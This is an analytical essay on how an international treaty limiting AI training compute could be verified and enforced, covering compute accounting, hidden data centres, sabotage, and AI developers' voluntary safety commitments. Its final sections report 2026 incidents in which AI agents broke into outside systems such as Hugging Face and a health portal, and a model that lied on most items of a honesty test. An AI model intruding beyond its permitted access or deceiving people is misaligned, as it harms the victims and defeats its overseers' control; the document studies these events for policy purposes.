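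The size of the state's chip stock matters just as much. With two million H100-equivalents, a 5 percent error could hide 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months instead of 16 years. If states keep adding chips, inspectors will have to keep reducing their percentage error to enforce the same limit.

Scher and Thiergart describe the aim of compute accounting as showing that a state has too few unexplained chip-hours to have committed a violation. The accounts can therefore clear a state, but a large number of unexplained chip-hours doesn't show that it cheated. The state may have kept poor records, run its chips inefficiently, or used them for many small projects, which the treaty allows because its limits apply to each model and not to the state's total compute.

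### The trouble with utilisation

Inspectors can count chips, and electricity meters can show how long they were running. Utilisation is much harder to measure. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software.

One solution is for inspectors to assume that developers did their declared work efficiently, and calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken. Suppose they assume 50 percent utilisation, but an honest developer achieves only 40 percent. The declared work would then account for only 80 percent of the chip-hours. The other 20 percent could have produced about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, so the developer would appear to have had enough spare compute for a serious breach. If inspectors instead assume 40 percent and a better team achieves 50 percent, the inspectors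 would miss the same amount of undeclared work.

Inspectors could reduce false alarms by helping honest developers run their chips more efficiently. This would give a rival technical help, but Baker and colleagues think the gains would be limited because developers already commonly reach about 50 percent efficiency when training models.

Inspectors can also estimate compute from power consumption, since chips use more electricity when they do more work. But power use also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result, so they may perform many more operations than the model requires. Inspectors could instead compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern they would expect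 from the declared work. To do that, they would need to predict accurately how each kind of work uses power on each kind of chip.

Keeping accounts for longer reduces only some errors. If monthly errors of 5 percent are random and independent, they average out to about 1.4 percent over a year. A wrong assumption about utilisation pushes every month's figure in the same direction, so the error stays at 5 percent.

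### Four claims to check

A state could produce an account that adds up perfectly but is false. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four claims that inspectors would need to confirm:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The declarations do not leave out any large data centres or collections of chips.

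This list adapts the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. North Korea's 1992 declaration appeared to be both incorrect and incomplete.

Inspectors could check that the declared work happened by rerunning parts of it. A developer would save its data, its code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got roughly the same results. If 5 percent of the stretches were falsely recorded, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were, the chance would fall to 39 percent. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false record, which is not yet certain.

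Reruns also require access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so they raise the same conflict between monitoring and security as weapons inspections do. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing centre that both sides guard. The centre could take in the developer's data and release little more than a verdict on compliance. Both sides would have to trust the centre's hardware.

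A treaty that limited only how many chips a state could own would need fewer checks, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. They would still have to look for hidden chips, and the state would have to give up harmless uses of computing power along with dangerous ones.

A system that checks whether states obey a rule on chip use is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors detect 90 percent of false declarations, 80 percent of forbidden projects that a state openly declares, 70 percent of undeclared work in known data centres and 30 percent of hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will probably use a hidden site, so better checks on declarations will do little to stop it.

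However, all four checks can produce false alarms. If each has a false alarm rate of 2 percent, an honest state faces at least one false alarm about 8 percent of the time. A state with a hidden site faces an alarm about 34 percent of the time, including false alarms from the other checks. That is still more than four times the honest state's rate, so the threat of suspension could deter cheating in the model used earlier. But most of the false alarms would come from checks that the cheating state avoided.

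### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. The table shows the state of each layer in July 2025, when the paper came out.

| Layer | Evidence | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Early versions existed, but were probably not secure enough |
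| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Needed research, and the strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Needed research, manufacturing and installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start fairly quickly |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Could start fairly quickly |
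| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Already in use for other purposes |

The security features already exist but are far from usable in a treaty. Some chips can run a test on private data without revealing the data to the tester, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI developer Anthropic. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own version of this technology and that of its competitor AMD. A treaty would have to rely on these features in chips that a suspected state owned and perhaps manufactured. If inspectors decided that existing chips were too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

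Sensors and network taps would be separate devices, so governments could add some versions to existing chips. Precise measurements might require one device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that most verification methods need years of research, although inspectors could often do without the missing technology if they had more physical access.

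Staff are a more immediate source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on its Gemini models listed 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With only 20 people, it would be 18 percent. These figures are not predictions, because real employees influence one another and may face severe punishment for talking. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people able to report a breach.

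With several layers, the parties can choose what counts as an alarm. Suppose two independent layers each detect half of all breaches and have a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If an alarm from either layer triggers a suspension, the detection rate is 75 percent and the false alarm rate is about 10 percent. If both are necessary, the rates are 25 percent and 0.25 percent. With the temptation and discount factor from the earlier example, the parties would need to suspend the treaty for one period in the first case and three in the second. But the treaty would be worth more in the second case, 9.9 instead of 9.2, because the parties would hardly ever suspend it by mistake.

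This works only if the layers are independent. A satellite image and an employee's report probably are, but two sensors that depend on the same estimate of utilisation are not.

### Sites missing from the account

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits fall. Inspectors can watch known chips and, in the worst case, have a data centre switched off, but neither helps with chips they don't know about.

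Cooling equipment makes large data centres fairly easy to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. It can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so such a small building with so much cooling looks unusual from above.

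A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer used a computer program to identify data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better, and they can combine images with electricity records, informants and other evidence.

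The test also used sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain.

Sales records help limit how many AI chips could be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Most of those may belong to ordinary companies that nobody has identified yet, so a million is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located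 sites containing only 15 percent of the total.

If states tracked all new chips from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Any chips they missed should matter less as those chips wear out or fall behind newer ones. Without tracking, hidden stocks could keep growing.

Inspectors may find a hidden site only after its work is finished. The table shows how long such a site would need to reach each limit at 40 percent utilisation.

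| Size of site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

With a limit of 10²⁵, the other parties would have 29 days to find the smaller site, agree on what it was and respond. The IAEA's board took nine months to reach its finding on North Korea. Governments might notice a site during construction, but switching it off after a training run has finished does not undo the run.

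A higher limit would give the other parties much more time to discover a breach. If somebody has a 3 percent chance each month of discovering the smaller site, the chance of discovering it before it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP is about 3 percent, but the chance of discovering it before it reaches 10²⁷ is 94 percent. A slow weapons project gave the other side the same advantage in the earlier calculations.

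### Detection and false alarm rates

How well an account could deter breaches depends on its detection and false alarm rates, and both rates depend on the threshold the parties set for raising an alarm.

This example again uses the 100,000 declared H100-equivalents, and assumes that the errors in each month's account follow a bell curve centred on zero. The parties set the alarm so that an honest state triggers it in 5 percent of months. The table shows how often the alarm would detect undeclared work done within a single month.

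| Typical error (standard deviation) | Detects an extra 10²⁴ FLOP | Detects an extra 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 61% |
| 2% | 12% | More than 99% |
| 1% | 25% | More than 99% |

In the trigger-strategy model, with a temptation of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, suspension can deter a breach only if the detection rate is at least 7.5 percent. A compute account with a typical error of 5 percent detects a breach of 10²⁴ FLOP at just under that rate, so no length of suspension would deter it. For a breach of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same account gives a much better signal than the one in the original example.

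With a false alarm rate of 5 percent per month, an honest state would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The parties would probably want a stricter alarm or a second source of evidence before suspending anything.

These calculations show what would follow from a given measuring error, but the system does not exist yet, so nobody can know its real error. There is even less evidence for the other rates.

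| Kind of breach | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False record of declared work | Depends on how much inspectors rerun and how reliable the reruns are | Unknown |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Depends on the measuring error, which is unknown | The parties can choose it, but only if they know the error |
| Undeclared site above 10 megawatts that nobody tried to disguise | Near 100% in one small test | Unknown |
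| Smaller undisguised site | None of four in the same test, unknown with other evidence | Unknown |
| Deliberately hidden site | Unknown | Unknown |

The missing false alarm rates matter because forbidden sites are probably rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which presumably are not breaching a treaty. Suppose that analysts examine 1,000 such sites, one of which is forbidden, and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest. They would have about 21 suspects, only one of which is a violator. The list would help inspectors decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for retaliation.

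The parties could measure some of these rates before relying on them, for instance by asking a willing data centre to leave known gaps in its accounts and counting how often inspectors notice. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests by skilled attackers. The parties would learn more from such trials about known data centres than about hidden ones, because a state that wants to hide a site may behave differently from a volunteer.

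### Below the limit

Even a perfect account would show only how much computing power went into a model. A training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would comply with a limit of 10²⁵ even if the model was dangerous, and a run over the limit might produce a harmless one. Inspectors could also test the models, which is part of the second claim in the list above. But Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such tests is still young, so inspectors might confirm that a developer ran the required tests without learning whether the model was safe.

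Developers can also make an existing model more capable by training it further, using far less computing power than the original training took. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap this further training at 10²³ FLOP. The 100,000 declared chips could do that much computation in 42 minutes. If measurements of the chips' use were off by 5 percent, the error could hide the same amount over 14 hours.

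Better algorithms will make any fixed compute limit less useful. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train when a treaty begins would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.2 × 10²³ after four. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 29 days for the training at the start of the treaty and less than nine hours four years later.

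The parties could keep lowering the limit, but each time they would need better measurements and would have to look for smaller sites. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, by a factor of about 1.6 a year according to the estimates Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, a site just small enough to escape notice in the satellite test could contain the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s after two years, up from 10,000.

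Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that a treaty could prevent breaches of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to give governments time to understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

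## How a state could answer a gap in the compute accounts

An agreement on compute accounts would achieve little without the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had begun to talk about AI, but neither had announced a limit on training or a duty to let the other side check anything.

In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models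 before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. According to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's own account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't describe them.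 Even a firm promise about military decisions would be very hard to check, because an outsider who sees a strike cannot see whether an officer approved it.

Trump has said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty on computing power does not look close. If states did sign one, the incident channel might be a useful start, since a state that saw a suspicious account would naturally ask about it first.

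### Five responses to a gap

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit each model to 10²⁵ FLOP, and B cannot explain a fifth of the chip-hours on its 100,000 declared H100-equivalents. B may have written slow software, or it may have trained a forbidden model. An efficient secret run on the missing chip-hours would take about 12 days, so a monthly account might reveal the gap only after the run had finished. With weekly accounts, A would have about five days left to respond. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking more often raises costs roughly in proportion. They add that checking faster helps little once political discussion takes longer than the checks.

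They list five responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Cost to B if it is innocent | Could it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Staff time | Only if B decides to stop |
| Focused investigation | Staff time and disruption | Possibly, if inspectors are already on site |
| More intrusive checks | Secrets that B cannot get back | Possibly, if B grants access quickly |
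| Precautionary pause | The use of its chips | Yes, in declared data centres |
| Partial or random penalty | Some of a penalty that it does not deserve | No, it can only deter in advance |

Asking B about the gap gives it time to invent an answer if it is guilty, but also commits it to a story that inspectors can test. If B blames slow software, the inspectors can run the software and measure its speed. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that found standing commissions of experts useful for settling such questions before they become accusations.

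In a focused investigation, inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to whatever looks suspicious. If B had falsified 1 percent of its training records, a sample of 50 would probably include no false ones, but a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it has a nuclear plant recount its entire stock, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues consider the expense useful because it gives honest states a reason to keep good records.

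More intrusive checks do more harm to an innocent state, because inspectors will still know what they learned after clearing it. A routine test might tell inspectors only whether B complied. After a gap, B could allow the test to reveal more detail, or let people examine its records directly, starting with its own employees and going as far as foreign inspectors who read its code.

### How doubt and fear of spying feed each other

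Daley argues that this conflict can get worse as each side tries to resolve it. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid of spying.

Better technology can speed up this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden run in a set of records can also reveal other things, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyze the records it has kept.

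Daley suggests designing monitoring systems to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state audit what the systems collect. He also wants the parties to test methods of cheating together before their negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents of an agreement cannot invent a new technical objection each time one is near. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

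His argument is plausible, but his historical evidence doesn't show how strong the cycle would be. The superpowers sometimes accepted intrusive monitoring, as at the Votkinsk missile factory, though watching trucks leave a factory reveals much less than examining how an AI developer trains its models.

A and B would be especially likely to fall into this cycle just after a gap appeared, when A would be most suspicious and B most afraid that A wanted a pretext for spying. They would do better to agree beforehand on how much extra access a gap of a given size requires.

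### Switching the chips off

A precautionary pause would stop any run in B's declared data centres while inspectors investigated. At $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. If B were honest but faced a false alarm in 5 percent of months, and each alarm led to a ten-day pause, it would lose about $29 million a year, or less than 2 percent of what the chips could earn. Customers who depend on the chips might lose much more.

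A might also demand pauses just to slow B down. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action that uses the verification system itself, such as locking chips remotely. The agreement could also require A to switch off some of its own chips whenever it demanded a pause. In Park's trade model, an accuser stays honest only if accusing brings no net gain, and a shared pause could work the same way. It would have to slow A's own work enough to discourage false accusations, but not so much that A ignored real evidence.

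If B is guilty, a pause mainly delays its run. B could continue from the last saved version of the model unless inspectors found the run and stopped it for good.

### Penalties for doubtful gaps

B could also commit a serious breach by splitting a forbidden run into pieces that are each too small to prove. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that parties might impose part of a penalty for an ambiguous violation, or the full penalty with some probability.

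Honest states have doubtful gaps too, so a small penalty for each gap would fall almost as heavily on them as on a state in breach. Suppose B breaches the agreement by spreading a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ten months, and the accounts have a typical error of 5 percent. If the parties accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, B will set off an alarm in about 7 percent of months. Over the ten months, B can expect about 0.7 alarms and an honest state 0.5.

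If the errors are random, the parties can do better by judging the total of the ten accounts. With the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they would catch B only about 16 percent of the time, but an alarm would be about three times as likely for a cheat as for an honest state, instead of one and a half times. The parties would have to wait ten months for this evidence, and B would have its model by then.

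### The deadlines in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of artificial superintelligence, has drafted treaty clauses for many of these responses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

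An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agency's 15-member council could order an inspection by majority vote, and the host would then have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so under such rules the Soviet Union could not have blocked an inspection at Sverdlovsk on its own.

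These deadlines suit small hidden sites better than large data centres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month to reach the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but one with 100,000 would need about seven hours. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A group of exactly 16 would need about five years to reach the main limit, and about six months to reach the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.

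Monitored chips would have to be switched off whenever the agency could not be confident enough about their use. Nobody would have to prove a breach first, so innocent states would lose the use of their chips whenever the verification technology fell short. A supporter could reply that a state can switch its chips back on, but may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. This reply is more convincing to someone who thinks a run just above the limit is likely to be dangerous.

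If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes. A member could take such action on "credible evidence", and in an emergency it would not have to wait for the council. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit is an attempt to create superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove intent.

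The draft agreement would allow one state to attack another over a false alarm. It requires such actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and lets members complain about misuse. But it allows states to skip the milder steps when time is short, and a state that fears a secret project will probably think time is short. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although lawyers disagree about how far that right covers the use of force against an attack that has not yet begun.

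*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a later MIRI version in which the United States and China lead the agreement and are the first members of its council. Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting a project. If the council had only these two members and needed a majority to act, the accused could block any finding against it. Each government would then have to judge the other on its own evidence and would face all the problems of private signals.

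### Withholding chips and markets

Trade penalties would let the parties punish a breach without ending inspections. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify whether countries oversee AI adequately. Members would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Daley also suggests suspending market access as one of several graduated penalties.

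A state that already has enough chips could finish a forbidden training run despite an export ban. Over time, the ban would limit how many models the state could train and how widely it could use them. Import restrictions would not stop a run either, but they could hurt a violator that makes its own chips.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China for competitive reasons, which weakens any threat to stop those sales. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington had also just tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China would have little reason to open its accounts if it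 expected to lose access to chips whether or not it complied.

The United States could instead offer more chips in return for compliance and withdraw them after a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying how buyers use exported chips might let governments replace broad bans with narrower rules, which would also bring chip companies more revenue. The main objection is that China could use the chips to catch up and then leave the agreement. Selling them in small batches would limit this risk, but each batch would give the United States less leverage. If Bessent is right that China's own chips are many years behind, the offer could be valuable now but will lose value as those chips improve.

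### Resuming the forbidden work

In the simplest form of reciprocity, A would answer B's breach by resuming its own large training runs. This would remove some of the advantage B hoped to gain, and A could do it without anyone's permission.

However, the parties would probably have limited these runs because they considered them dangerous. Suppose that each state's unrestricted training carries a 5 percent chance per year of an accident that would harm both. If B cheats, both states face that 5 percent risk, and if A resumes training as well, the risk rises to almost 10 percent. Punishing B would also endanger A, so B may doubt that A would do it.

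A's threat to resume restricted work is more credible if A fears falling behind B more than it fears the technology. Many governments might feel this way, but they would also be more tempted to cheat. If A fears the technology more, it has a better reason to keep the agreement, but its threat is less credible. A could respond by resuming only the less dangerous part of the restricted work, such as runs that slightly exceed the limit but pass agreed safety tests. B would lose less of its advantage, but it might believe that A would do it.

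Retaliation would also be hard to reverse. When a cartel ends a price war, the firms can go back to their old output, but A and B could not easily return to the abilities they had before resuming training. They could delete the new models, but neither could be sure the other had kept no copies, and their researchers would remember what they had learned.

### When a lead puts the violator beyond punishment

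All these penalties become weaker if a breach gives B a decisive lead, an advantage so large that others can no longer punish it severely. The finished secret weapon in the earlier calculations posed the same problem.

Nobody knows whether one forbidden training run could produce such a lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. With a lead of that length, B might gain half a year of advantage and then face years of sanctions. But they describe another scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and make progress much faster. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking, and late penalties would be much less useful.

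Daley notes that early warning of a rival's progress is valuable to both sides if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large lead would be decisive, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring, because it would help its rival respond in time. The states most worried about a decisive lead might therefore want verification most and be least able to get it.

Daley proposes monitoring training while it happens and agreeing on a rapid procedure for challenges. He observes that detecting a run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Late detection can still be of some use, because running a powerful model at scale also takes many chips. Making B give up hardware would therefore limit what it could do with the model, if B was still weak enough to be forced to comply.

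### Threatening sabotage

A could also try to stop the run. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter such attempts. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Unlike a pause, sabotage does not need B's cooperation, and it could work before the run finishes.

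The obvious danger is war, especially if B is innocent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could start with covert interference and make the later steps clear in advance, so that a rival could back down before anyone used bombs. That reduces the danger, but if A secretly corrupts B's training run and B blames a software fault, A has delayed the run without showing B that cheating brings punishment. If A makes sure B knows who did it, B may feel it has to retaliate.

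A would also need to know where to strike. A gap in the accounts might show that some of B's chip-hours were missing without showing which data centre had used them, and A could not attack a site it had not found. The threat could also make the accounts less reliable, because A could use the list of declared data centres to choose targets. An honest state might hide some of its chips to protect them.

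I would therefore rank sabotage well below a pause as a response to an unexplained gap.

### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

Another approach would make breaches harder to carry out. In *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 paper, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states use AI agents designed to refuse actions that would violate a particular treaty. If B relied on such agents to write its training software and manage its data centres, they would not help it run a forbidden project. The approach could matter more as AI systems replace some of the engineers who might otherwise report a breach or refuse to take part in it.

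A would need a way to check that B was really using these agents. Inspectors could run a sample of the recorded inputs through the approved model and see whether the outputs matched the records. But a model does not always produce exactly the same output from the same input, for example because of deliberate randomness or rounding errors that depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and think engineers could remove all of them fairly easily. They estimate that storing the records would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model.

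A match would show that the approved model had produced the recorded outputs, but not that it followed the treaty in situations nobody had tested. B might also have a second model without the restriction, and A could rule that out only by accounting for all the chips that could run it. Running it might take far fewer chips than a forbidden training run, so it could be even harder to find.

If agents reported breaches as well as refusing to help with them, A would have a new signal. B would probably resist this, because an agent that can send evidence abroad could also send secrets. B might accept agents that only refuse, but A would never learn of a refusal inside B's laboratory, and B could give the work to people instead.

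## Safety commitments among AI developers

AI developers have made promises about their internal conduct outside any treaty. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France, explaining which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would prevent them. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for a breach, and a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

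### Which promises outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the companies that had done so by December 2025, ten months after the French summit. The list includes ten of the original sixteen. xAI's first version was largely placeholders, and a fuller one came six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, which tracks such policies.

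The more important promises concern conduct that outsiders rarely see. The companies said they would assess risks before and during training, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and not develop a model at all if they could not make it safe enough. They also promised to report on all this, except where it would reveal sensitive commercial information. If a report leaves out a test, the company may have skipped the test or may be protecting a trade secret.

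METR counted how many of twelve frameworks contain each kind of promise. Its counts predate the changes that Anthropic made in 2026.

| Promise | Frameworks with it (of 12) | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Update the framework over time | 12 | The new text |
| Put safeguards on released models | 12 | A good deal, by using the model |
| Hold back a release if safeguards fall short | 9 | The release, but not the test results behind the decision |
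| Evaluate models at set times | 9 | Whatever results the company publishes |
| Protect model weights | 11 | Almost nothing, unless somebody steals them |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | 8 | Almost nothing |

Outsiders may not even know that a model exists if only the company's own staff use it.

### What the scores measure

Several groups have scored AI companies on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, examined sixteen companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023. It gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for the security of model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero in that category.

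A zero here means that a company published nothing that earned points. Its security might still be excellent, and it has a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help a thief. A company could also score well by describing precautions it does not take.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a similar limitation. In its summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. The panel could use companies' answers to a questionnaire as well as public documents, but those answers are also the companies' statements about themselves.

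Low scores would therefore be a poor trigger for punishment. If 60 percent of companies with weak security and 50 percent of companies with strong security published nothing about their security, silence would be only 1.2 times as likely from a company with weak security. In the trigger-strategy model with a temptation of 0.5, that ratio has to exceed 1.5.

Published documents can still expose some breaches. xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model lied 49 percent of the time.

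OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

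Google's case is harder to judge. That month it released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released documentation for a newer model, which suggests Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Outsiders could see the jump in performance but could not check the additional evaluations.

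Chayes and Chayes described this kind of dispute over ambiguous wording. An outside body could settle some of these disputes, but none has the power to do so before a release. The critics also relied heavily on figures and admissions that the companies had published themselves, and companies have a reason to publish less if publishing leads only to punishment.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

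In 2026, AI models broke into computer systems outside their developers' control several times, mostly during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists many of these incidents. The incidents are signals of how carefully a company contains its models, though they do not prove that it broke a particular promise.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay before the public knew |
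|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI identified its own agents | 3 days for the attack, 8 for the culprit |
| Anthropic's Claude entered three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs | Up to about 4 months |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies | May | Google disclosed it after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | About 4 months |
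| An AI agent entered an Australian health portal | June | An admission after the Hugging Face attack | About 3 months |

The attack on Hugging Face became public fastest because the victim noticed it. This fits Dai's argument that victims can monitor compliance with little effort. But if a developer skips a test or protects its model weights badly, the breach may harm nobody for months, leaving no victim to report it.

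The public list of incidents may also be far from complete. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation rather than a court finding, but if it is roughly right, outsiders had heard of only a small share of the incidents.

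Sometimes outsiders see an attack without knowing who was behind it. In September the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Punishing OpenAI on that evidence would have risked penalizing the wrong company, and punishing every developer would have penalized uninvolved companies.

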